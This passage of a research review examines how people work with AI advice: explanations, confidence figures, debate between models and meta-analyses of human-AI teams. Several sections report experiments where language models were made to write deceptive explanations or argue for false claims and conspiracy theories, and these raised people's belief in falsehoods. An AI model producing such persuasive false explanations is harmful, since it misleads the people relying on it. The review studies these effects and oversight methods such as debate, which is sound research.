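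Overall accuracy hardly moved, going from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on those it got right, theirs rose by 7.3 percentage points. Weighting each change by its share of the questions gives

$$0.653 \times 7.3 - 0.347 \times 16.1 \approx -0.8$$

If the same two changes occurred with a system that was right 95% of the time, people would gain about 6 points (0.95 × 7.3 − 0.05 × 16.1). The explanations would seem to help a lot, although people would correct little more than half as many of the system's errors as before. The changes would probably differ in size with a different system.

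Offering alternatives didn't help much either. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on a dataset about lying models and 16% of the time on one about values. They would have done better by picking at random. They didn't know which answer the model preferred, so something else must have drawn them to the wrong one, perhaps its rationale or its plausibility.

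Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons and don't claim that the assistance caused the changes. No group saw the possible answers without rationales, so the answers alone might have had the same effect.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested similar help from a system that was clearly stronger. Across eight sets of questions on reasoning, knowledge and deception, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, while the majority vote of unaided people scored 49.9%. The researchers offered help only on the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with a brief explanation of each. On these questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

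This meets the definition of complementarity, but on 122 test questions the lead over the model is less than one question. Most of the improvement came from people adopting the model's correct suggestions. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Unlike the people in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, they did not get worse at the latter.

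### Explanations that are quick to check

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* argues that many explanations fail because they don't make checking the AI any easier. People weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, so an explanation that saves no effort gives them no new reason to check. For example, checking a highlighted sentence in a beer review takes about as much work as reading the whole review.

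The paper tests this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits connected to the start, and a simulated AI named an exit. The AI was not stronger than people working alone, since it was right 80% of the time and they had scored 83.5% in pilot studies. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer. The other half also saw its path drawn on the maze, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

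The drawn path did not reliably change how often people accepted wrong answers in small mazes (10 × 10 squares) or medium ones (25 × 25). In large mazes (50 × 50), where it saved the most work, it made people accept wrong answers less often and raised their accuracy.

A second experiment gave the path in words (left, up, right, and so on). This contained the same information as the drawing, but people had to trace it on the maze themselves. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no path. In a follow-up, the drawn line changed colour after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

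People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. This suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about how much effort to make, and that low-paid participants in other experiments may have relied on the system more than they would have with more at stake.

Explanations were unusually likely to help in the mazes, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw and every right answer with a valid path. That isn't guaranteed with a real system. The paper compares the drawn path to a chess engine's line, but the two are closely similar only when the opponent's replies are forced, as in the queen sacrifice described earlier.

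Highlighting has also helped people solve chess puzzles. The method in *Explain Your Move* (2019) marks the pieces that matter most to a particular move, and it can do this separately for each of an engine's top three moves. Highlights suit puzzles because they narrow down where to look and a player can usually confirm a winning move herself.

The best results from a real workplace task come from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 employees inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All saw a quality score from an AI system and a picture of a faultless board. Half also saw a heatmap that coloured the places where the system suspected a defect. A second experiment used the same design with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest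 X-rays, seven of which showed lesions.

Because most of the images were normal, the researchers used balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of normal images judged correctly and the percentage of abnormal images judged correctly. Someone who calls every image normal scores 50%.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiology, score only | Radiology, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
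| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| System alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory, workers with heatmaps followed more of the system's correct predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones, and they took no longer per board. Nearly three quarters of them did better than the system alone. This fits the result from the mazes, because a coloured patch points to one part of the board, which the worker can compare with the faultless board beside it. People recruited online, with no factory experience, also did better with heatmaps, by 6.3 points.

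The radiologists had no such reference picture. Heatmaps made them more likely to follow correct predictions, but also less likely to overrule wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues write in their discussion that the heatmaps helped experts overrule wrong predictions, but their figures support this only for the factory experiment. The radiologists improved by raising fewer false alarms. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heatmaps, while the system alone found 71.4%.

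The evidence about wrong predictions is also limited, despite the thousands of assessments. The published detection rates imply that the system made only five mistakes in each experiment (two missed defects or lesions and three false alarms). The rates in the bottom row of the table are therefore based on only five circuit boards and five X-rays, and other mistakes might have been easier or harder to spot.

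Neither experiment had a group that worked without AI, so the results show what a heatmap adds to a score but not whether people did better than they would have alone. They also don't establish that the system was stronger than its users. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, found that 76 of the 87 studies that compared people with and without AI help reported positive outcomes. But it found both positive and negative effects from explaining the AI's output or showing its uncertainty.

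### Evidence without a verdict

Another approach is to give the user the material she needs to make a judgement, but not the system's own judgement. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. A separate AI program searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. Over 1,918 sentences, the program was right 87.7% of the time and individual people were right 75.1% of the time.

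The researchers let the program decide the sentences it was confident about and had people judge the rest. The program checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of checks that gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or lower, the program was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Combining the program's confident verdicts with people's votes on the other sentences gave 89.3% accuracy overall. The program was therefore stronger than people across the whole task but weaker on the sentences used to compare explanations.

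Ten separate groups then rated sentences on which the program had low confidence. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the program's output. Only the group that saw search results and quotations, without the program's reasoning or verdict, did significantly better than the unaided group. They were right on 73.3% of the 280 sentences. Their accuracy was 79.3% when the program's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for the unaided group. When the verdict was wrong, they scored 64.0% and the unaided group 61.5%, which was not a significant difference. The quotations may have been useful even when the program drew the wrong conclusion from them.

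People who saw the quotations, the reasoning and the verdict together scored 86% where the program was right. But where it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided people, and the overall gain disappeared. Showing the verdict with a confidence figure also caused a significant drop on the program's mistakes, but showing the verdict alone did not. Bansal and colleagues had found much the same pattern with beer reviews.

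Another group saw two complete sets of output, one for and one against the sentence being accurate. Seeing both didn't help people when the program was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the output.

When the researchers collected more ratings from people who saw quotations and used the majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%, beating both the program alone and the program combined with unaided people. This is a clear case of complementarity with a system that is stronger overall, but it depended on giving people only the cases where the program was weak. Someone who uses a strong system for everything doesn't have cases selected for them in this way.

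In a later round, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display with a verdict and confidence made people less accurate. These participants came from the same pool but had had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Some of the change may have come from less able participants dropping out. Even so, an explanation that helps in one session may become useless or harmful as the user gets better at the task.

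### Confidence as a simpler aid

If people mainly need to know when to overrule a system, a good confidence figure might be enough without any explanation. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how good the figure has to be. Their 110 participants watched dots in four colours move down a screen for three seconds and named the most common colour. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. They did this 100 times and learned the correct answer each time.

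The researchers varied how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is useless for telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| AI accuracy | How well confidence separates right from wrong | People before advice | People after advice |
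|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

With accuracy fixed at 66%, better confidence figures led to better decisions. More surprisingly, the AI in the last row, which was right only 55% of the time but gave very informative confidence figures, helped people more than three of the AIs that were right 66% of the time. People could accept its answers when its confidence was high and rely on their own judgment when it was low.

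The experiment had no condition with explanations, so it can't show whether they help more than showing the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues tested this directly and found that adding explanations to confidence brought no significant improvement. In Google DeepMind's study, showing confidence with a verdict did lead to overreliance, but it had little chance to help because the researchers had chosen sentences on which the AI's confidence was low.

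Real systems also score well below 0.99. Shi and colleagues measured 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Google Gemini's. Both are lower than the value for the second AI in the table, whose users reached only 69%.

Li and Steyvers also worked out how much an ideal user could gain. She keeps her own answer when the AI's confidence is below a certain cutoff and takes the AI's answer when it is above. Her score then follows the formula for rejected answers given earlier. With the best cutoff, the shares of the system's correct answers (*f*) and wrong answers (*d*) that she rejects are

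$$f = \Phi(r), \qquad d = \Phi(r+s), \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{logit}(h) - \operatorname{logit}(a)}{s} - \frac{s}{2}$$

*a* is the system's accuracy, *h* is the user's, and *s* is the gap between the system's average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones, measured in standard deviations after a logit transformation. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

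An ideal user who is right 53% of the time alone could work with a system that is right 66% of the time and whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones at 0.89. This user would reject 12% of the system's correct answers and 71% of its errors, and would score 75.1%. The real participants in that condition scored 73%, so they used the system's confidence quite well.

If the system is right 95% of the time and its confidence is just as informative, the ideal user rejects 22% of its errors and fewer than 1% of its correct answers. She scores 95.3%, 0.3 points more than the system alone. Raising the separation to 0.99 would increase her advantage over the system to 1.8 points. As in the earlier calculation, a real user would probably gain less, because the questions the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for her too.

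## Experiments with persuasive or false explanations

A language model can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. People who are good at the task may spot the flaw, but those who most need help often can't. Researchers have studied this by making explanations more persuasive and by giving people explanations of wrong answers.

### Explanations written to persuade

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people decide 20 cases each. Half judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, and the other half judged whether a person in US census data earned more than about $108,000 in today's money. Everyone saw a table of facts about each case and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants got no explanation. The rest saw one that the researchers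 had requested in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or a style of "propaganda and logical fallacies". All participants learned the right answer after each case.

One case was a 28-year-old manager who worked only 28 hours a week. GPT-4o predicted a high income, and each of the three explanations reconciled this with her short hours differently. The neutral one mentioned bonuses and stock options, and the persuasive one suggested a high hourly wage. The propaganda version called the short week a strategic choice and described her "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". No explanation gave the participant a way to check the prediction.

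The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. But in an exploratory analysis, explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones, and people who saw only the prediction were better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. People took longest to decide when the explanation was written as propaganda, and they agreed with the model less often than when the explanation was neutral, perhaps because the propaganda was too obvious.

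Marusich and colleagues also counted how many people did better than the model:

| What participants saw | Participants who beat the model |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 24 of 80 (30.0%) |
| Neutral explanation | 25 of 80 (31.2%) |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
| Propaganda | 19 of 80 (23.8%) |

These differences are not statistically significant, and luck could account for many of the wins. If the model is right on 14 of a participant's 20 cases, which is close to its real accuracy, and she overrules it on three cases at random, there is a 20% chance that at least two of the three were mistakes and she beats it. The experiment also had no group working without the model, so it doesn't show whether the model was stronger than the participants, or by how much.

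### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. People do this task badly alone. Some workers saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search program had found. Others saw an explanation by ChatGPT, which had the same paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

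The explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. The paragraphs did about as well, at 73%, but took people two and a half minutes per claim instead of one. The picture changes when the claims are split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right:

| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
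| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Two opposed explanations | 73% | 56% |

Workers shown a wrong explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests they mostly didn't notice the difference. Adding the paragraphs didn't significantly help, even though workers took the time to read them.

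Workers who rejected a wrong explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A worker could catch this without knowing anything about Hughes. A stronger model would presumably contradict itself less often.

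ChatGPT made those errors by itself, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) produced false explanations on purpose for *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They had an older model, GPT-3, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for news headlines, and kept 28 headlines with one honest and one deceptive explanation each. 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's feedback, and could change their rating. About half saw only a label, "true" or "false", and the others also saw an explanation. The feedback was deceptive about half the time, and participants learned this only at the end.

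A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. The label caused most of the harm, but adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by a further 0.32 and 0.72 points, or more than 40% each.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false stories are more novel and emotional. Part of the difference may come from the scale. Someone who rates a true headline 4.5 can raise that rating by only half a point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by 3.5 points after a deceptive one.

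The researchers tested whether certain traits protected people from deception, and found little evidence that they did. Participants who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people question the first answer that comes to mind, were not significantly harder to deceive. People who said they knew a lot about the topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation, perhaps because they were overconfident. Trust in AI made people more vulnerable to a label alone, but made no significant difference when the label came with an explanation.

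A logical flaw in the explanation did help people doubt false headlines. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, an earlier version of the work, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) estimated that belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation didn't logically support its verdict. That difference is about as large as the average effect of adding a deceptive explanation. For true headlines, the difference between logically valid and invalid explanations was not significant.

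One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI said this was true because the organisation had announced a bus tour with a different name. A reader can see that the tour wouldn't prove the headline without knowing whether the tour was real. But checking the logic won't catch an argument whose only fault is a false premise. For example, "This move wins because it traps the queen" is logical, but a beginner still has to work out whether the queen is trapped.

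Even an empty reason may be somewhat persuasive, so researchers have tried placebic explanations in chess lessons. These are sentences that sound like reasons but add no information.

### Chess with lying advisers

A few amateurs interested in AI safety organised informal online games of "deception chess", in which a weak player faced a stronger computer opponent and took advice from three people who were better at chess than he was. One adviser wanted him to win, and the other two secretly wanted him to lose. The organisers hoped to learn whether people could use advice from AI systems on problems they don't understand when some of that advice is deceptive.

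In the first game, the player's rating was very roughly 850, the advisers' about 1,550 and the computer's about 1,250. The player won. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to score 0.09 points per game, so the advice probably helped. But the ratings were guesses, and the computer gave away a pawn for nothing.

The player won without working out which adviser was honest. For the first half of the game, the liars mostly suggested good moves to gain his confidence. When the honest adviser mistakenly recommended a queen move, one of the liars called it a plot, and the player chose a more cautious move that turned out to be the best one. Later the honest adviser suggested a way to simplify into a winning endgame, but the player rejected it because it looked suspicious. After the game, he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest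 adviser.

The second player was new to chess, and he lost. His decisive mistake was following a liar's advice to capture a rook with his knight, which let White take his queen. The honest adviser insisted that the capture was a terrible blunder, but time was running out and the player made the move immediately. He could have checked the warning by looking at what White's queen was attacking.

Other disagreements were harder for him to settle. The advisers could discuss little more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general principles. This made it harder for the honest adviser to justify his suggestions, because a principle can sound just as sensible when it doesn't fit the position.

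The organiser ran only these two games. The player won one of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 99% for his chance of winning. In the second game, the skill gap was wider and the time pressure greater than in the first, the player misread chess notation, and there was a misunderstanding about how many advisers were lying. It isn't possible to tell which of these caused his loss. There were no comparison games with only honest advisers or with no advisers.

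The games show that an honest expert can give bad advice and a liar can give good advice by accident, so a single move is poor evidence of who is honest. To measure how often lies succeed, an experimenter could ask many players to choose single moves in fixed positions, assign honest and lying advisers at random, and grade every choice with an engine.

### Hearing the other side

One possible remedy for a misleading explanation is to show people the case for the other answer too. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) offers some hope that this can work. In its experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that had been instructed to argue either for or against the theory. The truth had no consistent advantage, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy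 even rated the model as more informative. But giving participants a correction afterwards reversed the effect of the case for the conspiracy.

Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain both why each claim was true and why it was false, then showed participants the two explanations side by side. This raised participants' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where that explanation was right.

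It fell because ChatGPT could often write a convincing case for the wrong side. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT wrote in one explanation that he ranked third and in the other, correctly, that he ranked fifth. Someone who doesn't follow baseball can't choose between them without looking up the ranking. In about 42% of their written comments, workers said they picked the side that seemed stronger. In another 27%, both explanations supported the same answer, which was a useful clue that ChatGPT couldn't make a good case for the other one.

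Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the system is right. Opposed explanations cost 14 points when ChatGPT was right and gained 21 when it was wrong. If *a* is the system's accuracy and these effects stay the same, the two balance when

$$14a = 21(1-a)$$

which gives an accuracy of 60%. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, so showing both sides lowered overall accuracy to about 69%, compared with 74% for a single explanation. With a system that was right 95% of the time, it would cost about 12 points. Jain and colleagues, who tested two-sided output on claims where their program was often wrong, found that it neither helped nor hurt.

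Hearing both sides is therefore a poor way to use a strong system that gives its honest best answer. It makes more sense when the user has reason to think the system may be arguing for the wrong answer.

### Debates with human judges

AI safety researchers have developed this idea into a method called debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one. Experimenters usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

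Many early experiments used questions about a long text that both debaters read, while the judge saw only their arguments (*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, 2025). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results. Short debates didn't help judges in 2022. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the text was hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong models substantially helped human judges. Making the debaters more persuasive also improved the judges' accuracy, so persuasiveness may do less harm when both sides have it.

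Hiding a text from the judge is a convenient way to make the debaters know more than she does, but it doesn't make them more skilled. She could probably answer the question if she had the text, and a debater can give her the missing fact. This is like covering part of the board in front of a strong chess player. Her advisers could tell her where the hidden pieces stood, and she could work out the rest. A beginner, however, can see the whole board and still not know which of two plans is better, even if each adviser shows a line of play in which his own plan ends well.

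Results are less encouraging when no information is hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study with AI judges found that debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views and half were sceptical of those views. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o that could cite scientific sources, so they had some information that the judges lacked. Each session had three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

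Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Most of debate's advantage came from judges with mainstream views. For sceptical judges, the difference between debate and consultancy was not significant.

The average for consultancy hides two large and opposite effects. This is how often judges were right after listening to a single adviser:

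| | Judge was right at first | Judge was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser argued for the right answer | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 49.3% | 18.9% |

When a single adviser argued for the wrong answer, about half of the judges who were initially correct abandoned the right answer. Averaged across cells, weighted by number of sessions, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when the adviser was wrong. These effects cancel out because the researchers made the adviser wrong about half the time.

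If judges responded the same way to a more accurate adviser, they would match the debate group's 70.1% once the adviser was right about 70% of the time. Debate's advantage in this experiment therefore depends on the adviser being very unreliable. That is a fair comparison if the concern is deliberate deception, but a chess engine or a good diagnostic program is right much more often.

Carro and colleagues ran experiments without a hidden text. In these, 507 people judged pairs of statements about ten unfamiliar developments in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. It went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy, which made people more confident but not more accurate.

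Judges' accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount after debate, but it started below chance. The researchers had balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. At those sizes, the 9-point difference between the groups' final scores has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to +24 points, and the debate group's final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing.

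Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. This comes closer to testing whether people learned something they could use elsewhere, although they answered immediately. The group scored 58.4%, which was not significantly above chance. When Carro and colleagues pooled judges' votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

These judges could see everything in the question, and the debaters were presumably far more capable. But Carro and colleagues note that the questions were hard because they required specialised knowledge, not many steps of reasoning. A debater could still help by supplying a fact. Neither experiment tested the harder question of whether debate helps a person choose between two plans that she lacks the skill to evaluate.

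*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to testing a gap in skill, using code and logic problems, but its judges were AI models. Debate beat consultancy only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. The honest adviser in the second chess game gave this kind of critique when he warned against taking the rook, but the player didn't check it.

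## Meta-analyses of human-AI experiments

The result of a single experiment depends on its task, its participants and chance. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments and measures how much they differ. Two large meta-analyses by the same three researchers seem to disagree about whether explanations matter.

### Putting different results on one scale

Some experimenters count correct answers, and others measure minutes or grade essays. To average such results, reviewers divide the difference between two groups by how much individuals vary within the groups. A common version is Hedges' *g*:

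$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right) \times \frac{\text{mean}_1 - \text{mean}_2}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

The first factor corrects for the tendency of small experiments to overestimate the difference, where *n* is the number of people in each group. When a lower number is better, as with time or errors, reviewers reverse the sign. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

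*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) includes an experiment in which people judged from photos whether the fat content of meals was above a certain level. They were right 74% of the time when they saw an AI's answer with explanations, and 68% of the time when they saw only the answer. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so the effect size, *g*, is 0.50. In another experiment, on choosing insulin doses, explanations raised accuracy by only 5 points, but *g* is 0.59 because participants' scores were closer together. A larger *g* therefore doesn't always mean a larger gain in accuracy.

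Reviewers also have to choose what to compare the pair with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over people | Gain over the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

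The AI seems to improve on what people do alone more for hotel reviews than for birds. But on hotel reviews, the AI would have done better without the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

### The average pair

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched through 5,126 papers and kept 74 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes because many tested several kinds of help or measured performance in several ways.

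People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with AI would beat a randomly chosen person without it about two-thirds of the time. But the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07).

Results varied widely around these averages. In 140 of the 315 effect sizes that measured accuracy on decision tasks, the pair outperformed the better of the human and the AI working alone. Compared with the better of the two, the pair did worse by 0.27 when people had to choose an answer or give a number, but better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

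In October 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues published an update that covers only generative AI. AI agents found the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers. The update contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review, but the results are similar:

| | 2024 review | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
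| Effect sizes behind the second figure | 370 | 171 |

Fewer than one in ten of the update's effect sizes had a score for the AI alone, because the researchers no longer required one. The −0.35 is therefore based on 54 experiments, which may differ from the rest. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results changes it to −0.20, which is still significantly below zero.

The estimated gains over people alone may be somewhat too high. In both reviews, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains, which can happen when small experiments with disappointing results go unpublished. Neither review found clear signs of this in the comparison with the better of the person alone and the AI alone.

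The update also depends on AI agents having read the papers correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different company check another 30. The model found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. They describe their own checks as a sanity check and call for larger independent ones.

### Larger gains with a stronger AI

In the 2024 review, the average gain over people alone was 0.74 when the AI was stronger than the people and 0.40 when the people were stronger. The update found a difference in the same direction (*p* = 0.007), mostly in decision-making tasks.

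Taken at face value, the figures mean that people with AI help scored 0.74 higher than people alone and 0.54 lower than the AI alone, so they closed a little more than half of the gap between themselves and the AI. Copying every AI answer would have closed all of it, so the gain doesn't mean that people work especially well with strong systems.

Chance may also exaggerate the difference. If the people working alone score low by chance, the AI is more likely to count as the stronger partner, and the people who had its help look better by comparison. The handbook of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, warns about this problem whenever reviewers relate an effect to the comparison group's score. With 50 people in that group, chance typically shifts their average by about 0.14 standard deviations, so it could explain some of the gap between 0.74 and 0.40, but probably not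 most of it.

### The disagreement about explanations

In the 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues sorted their effect sizes by whether participants had seen an explanation of the AI's output:

| | With explanation | Without explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of effect sizes | 142 | 228 |
| Pair against people alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.25 | −0.21 |

The differences were not significant, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might pay less attention to explanations and more to the type of task and how the work is divided. But in the update, they found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002). They report this link only for gains over people alone, so it doesn't suggest that explanations help the pair outperform a stronger AI.

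Both findings could be true, because the reviews cover different systems. Most of the AI in the first review was not generative, and an explanation from such a program might be a few highlighted words. The second covers only generative AI such as chatbots, which can write out their reasons and often answer questions about them.

But neither review tested what explanations add to an AI's answer. Every effect size compares people who had AI with people who had none, or with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues also treated explanations as a moderator, meaning they checked whether experiments with explanations had larger effects than experiments without them.

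Experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, and any of these could produce the link. Suppose explanations have no effect at all. AI help is worth 0.8 in experiments where the AI is much stronger than people and 0.3 where the two are about equal. If the AI is much stronger in 80% of the experiments with explanations but only 40% of the others, the averages are

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.70 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.50$$

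The experiments with explanations show a larger gain, even though the explanations had no effect. Something similar could easily have happened in the update, because an AI is more likely to give an explanation when it answers a question than when it helps to draft a story, and the update found that AI was further ahead of people in decision tasks than in creative ones.

The review by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI advice with explanations improved people's performance with an effect size of 0.72 when the task used text, but only 0.01 when it used tables of data. Seven of the eight results on tables came from predicting whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, where people scored about 60% with or without help. The eighth came from guessing people's incomes from census data, and its effect size was 0.78. The low average for tables may therefore be due to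 the defendant prediction tasks rather than the table format.

Cochrane calls comparisons between experiments "entirely observational", since researchers can randomly assign people to groups within an experiment but don't randomly assign them to experiments. A pattern across experiments can even be the opposite of the pattern within each one. Cochrane therefore considers differences within experiments more reliable.

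Testing many moderators also produces some false positives. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a separate analysis for each moderator in the update and didn't correct for the number of tests. A *p*-value of 0.002 would still be significant after a strict correction for 20 tests, so chance is a less likely explanation than some other difference between the experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and say controlled experiments are needed to identify what causes the differences.

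The same caution applies to the 2024 finding. If researchers added explanations mainly to harder tasks, the averages could fail to show a real benefit. The estimates are also imprecise. If the two groups of effect sizes are treated as independent, the published intervals imply that gains with explanations could be anywhere from about 0.20 lower to 0.14 higher than gains without them. The review therefore can't rule out a small benefit, and Vaccaro and colleagues overstate the result when they write that explanations don't affect how well people and AI work together.

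### The same advice with and without an explanation

A better test pools experiments that gave some people an AI's answer and others the same answer with an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues found 11 such comparisons, with 999 observations. People given explanations did better by 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30, so the data are consistent with a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm. People given explained advice did better than people with no help by 0.59, but that figure includes the benefit of the answer itself.

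The 11 results range from −0.55, for rules that explained predictions about reoffending, to 1.36, for examples that explained insulin doses. The largest result comes from an experiment with only about 15 people in each group. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between −0.59 and 0.74.

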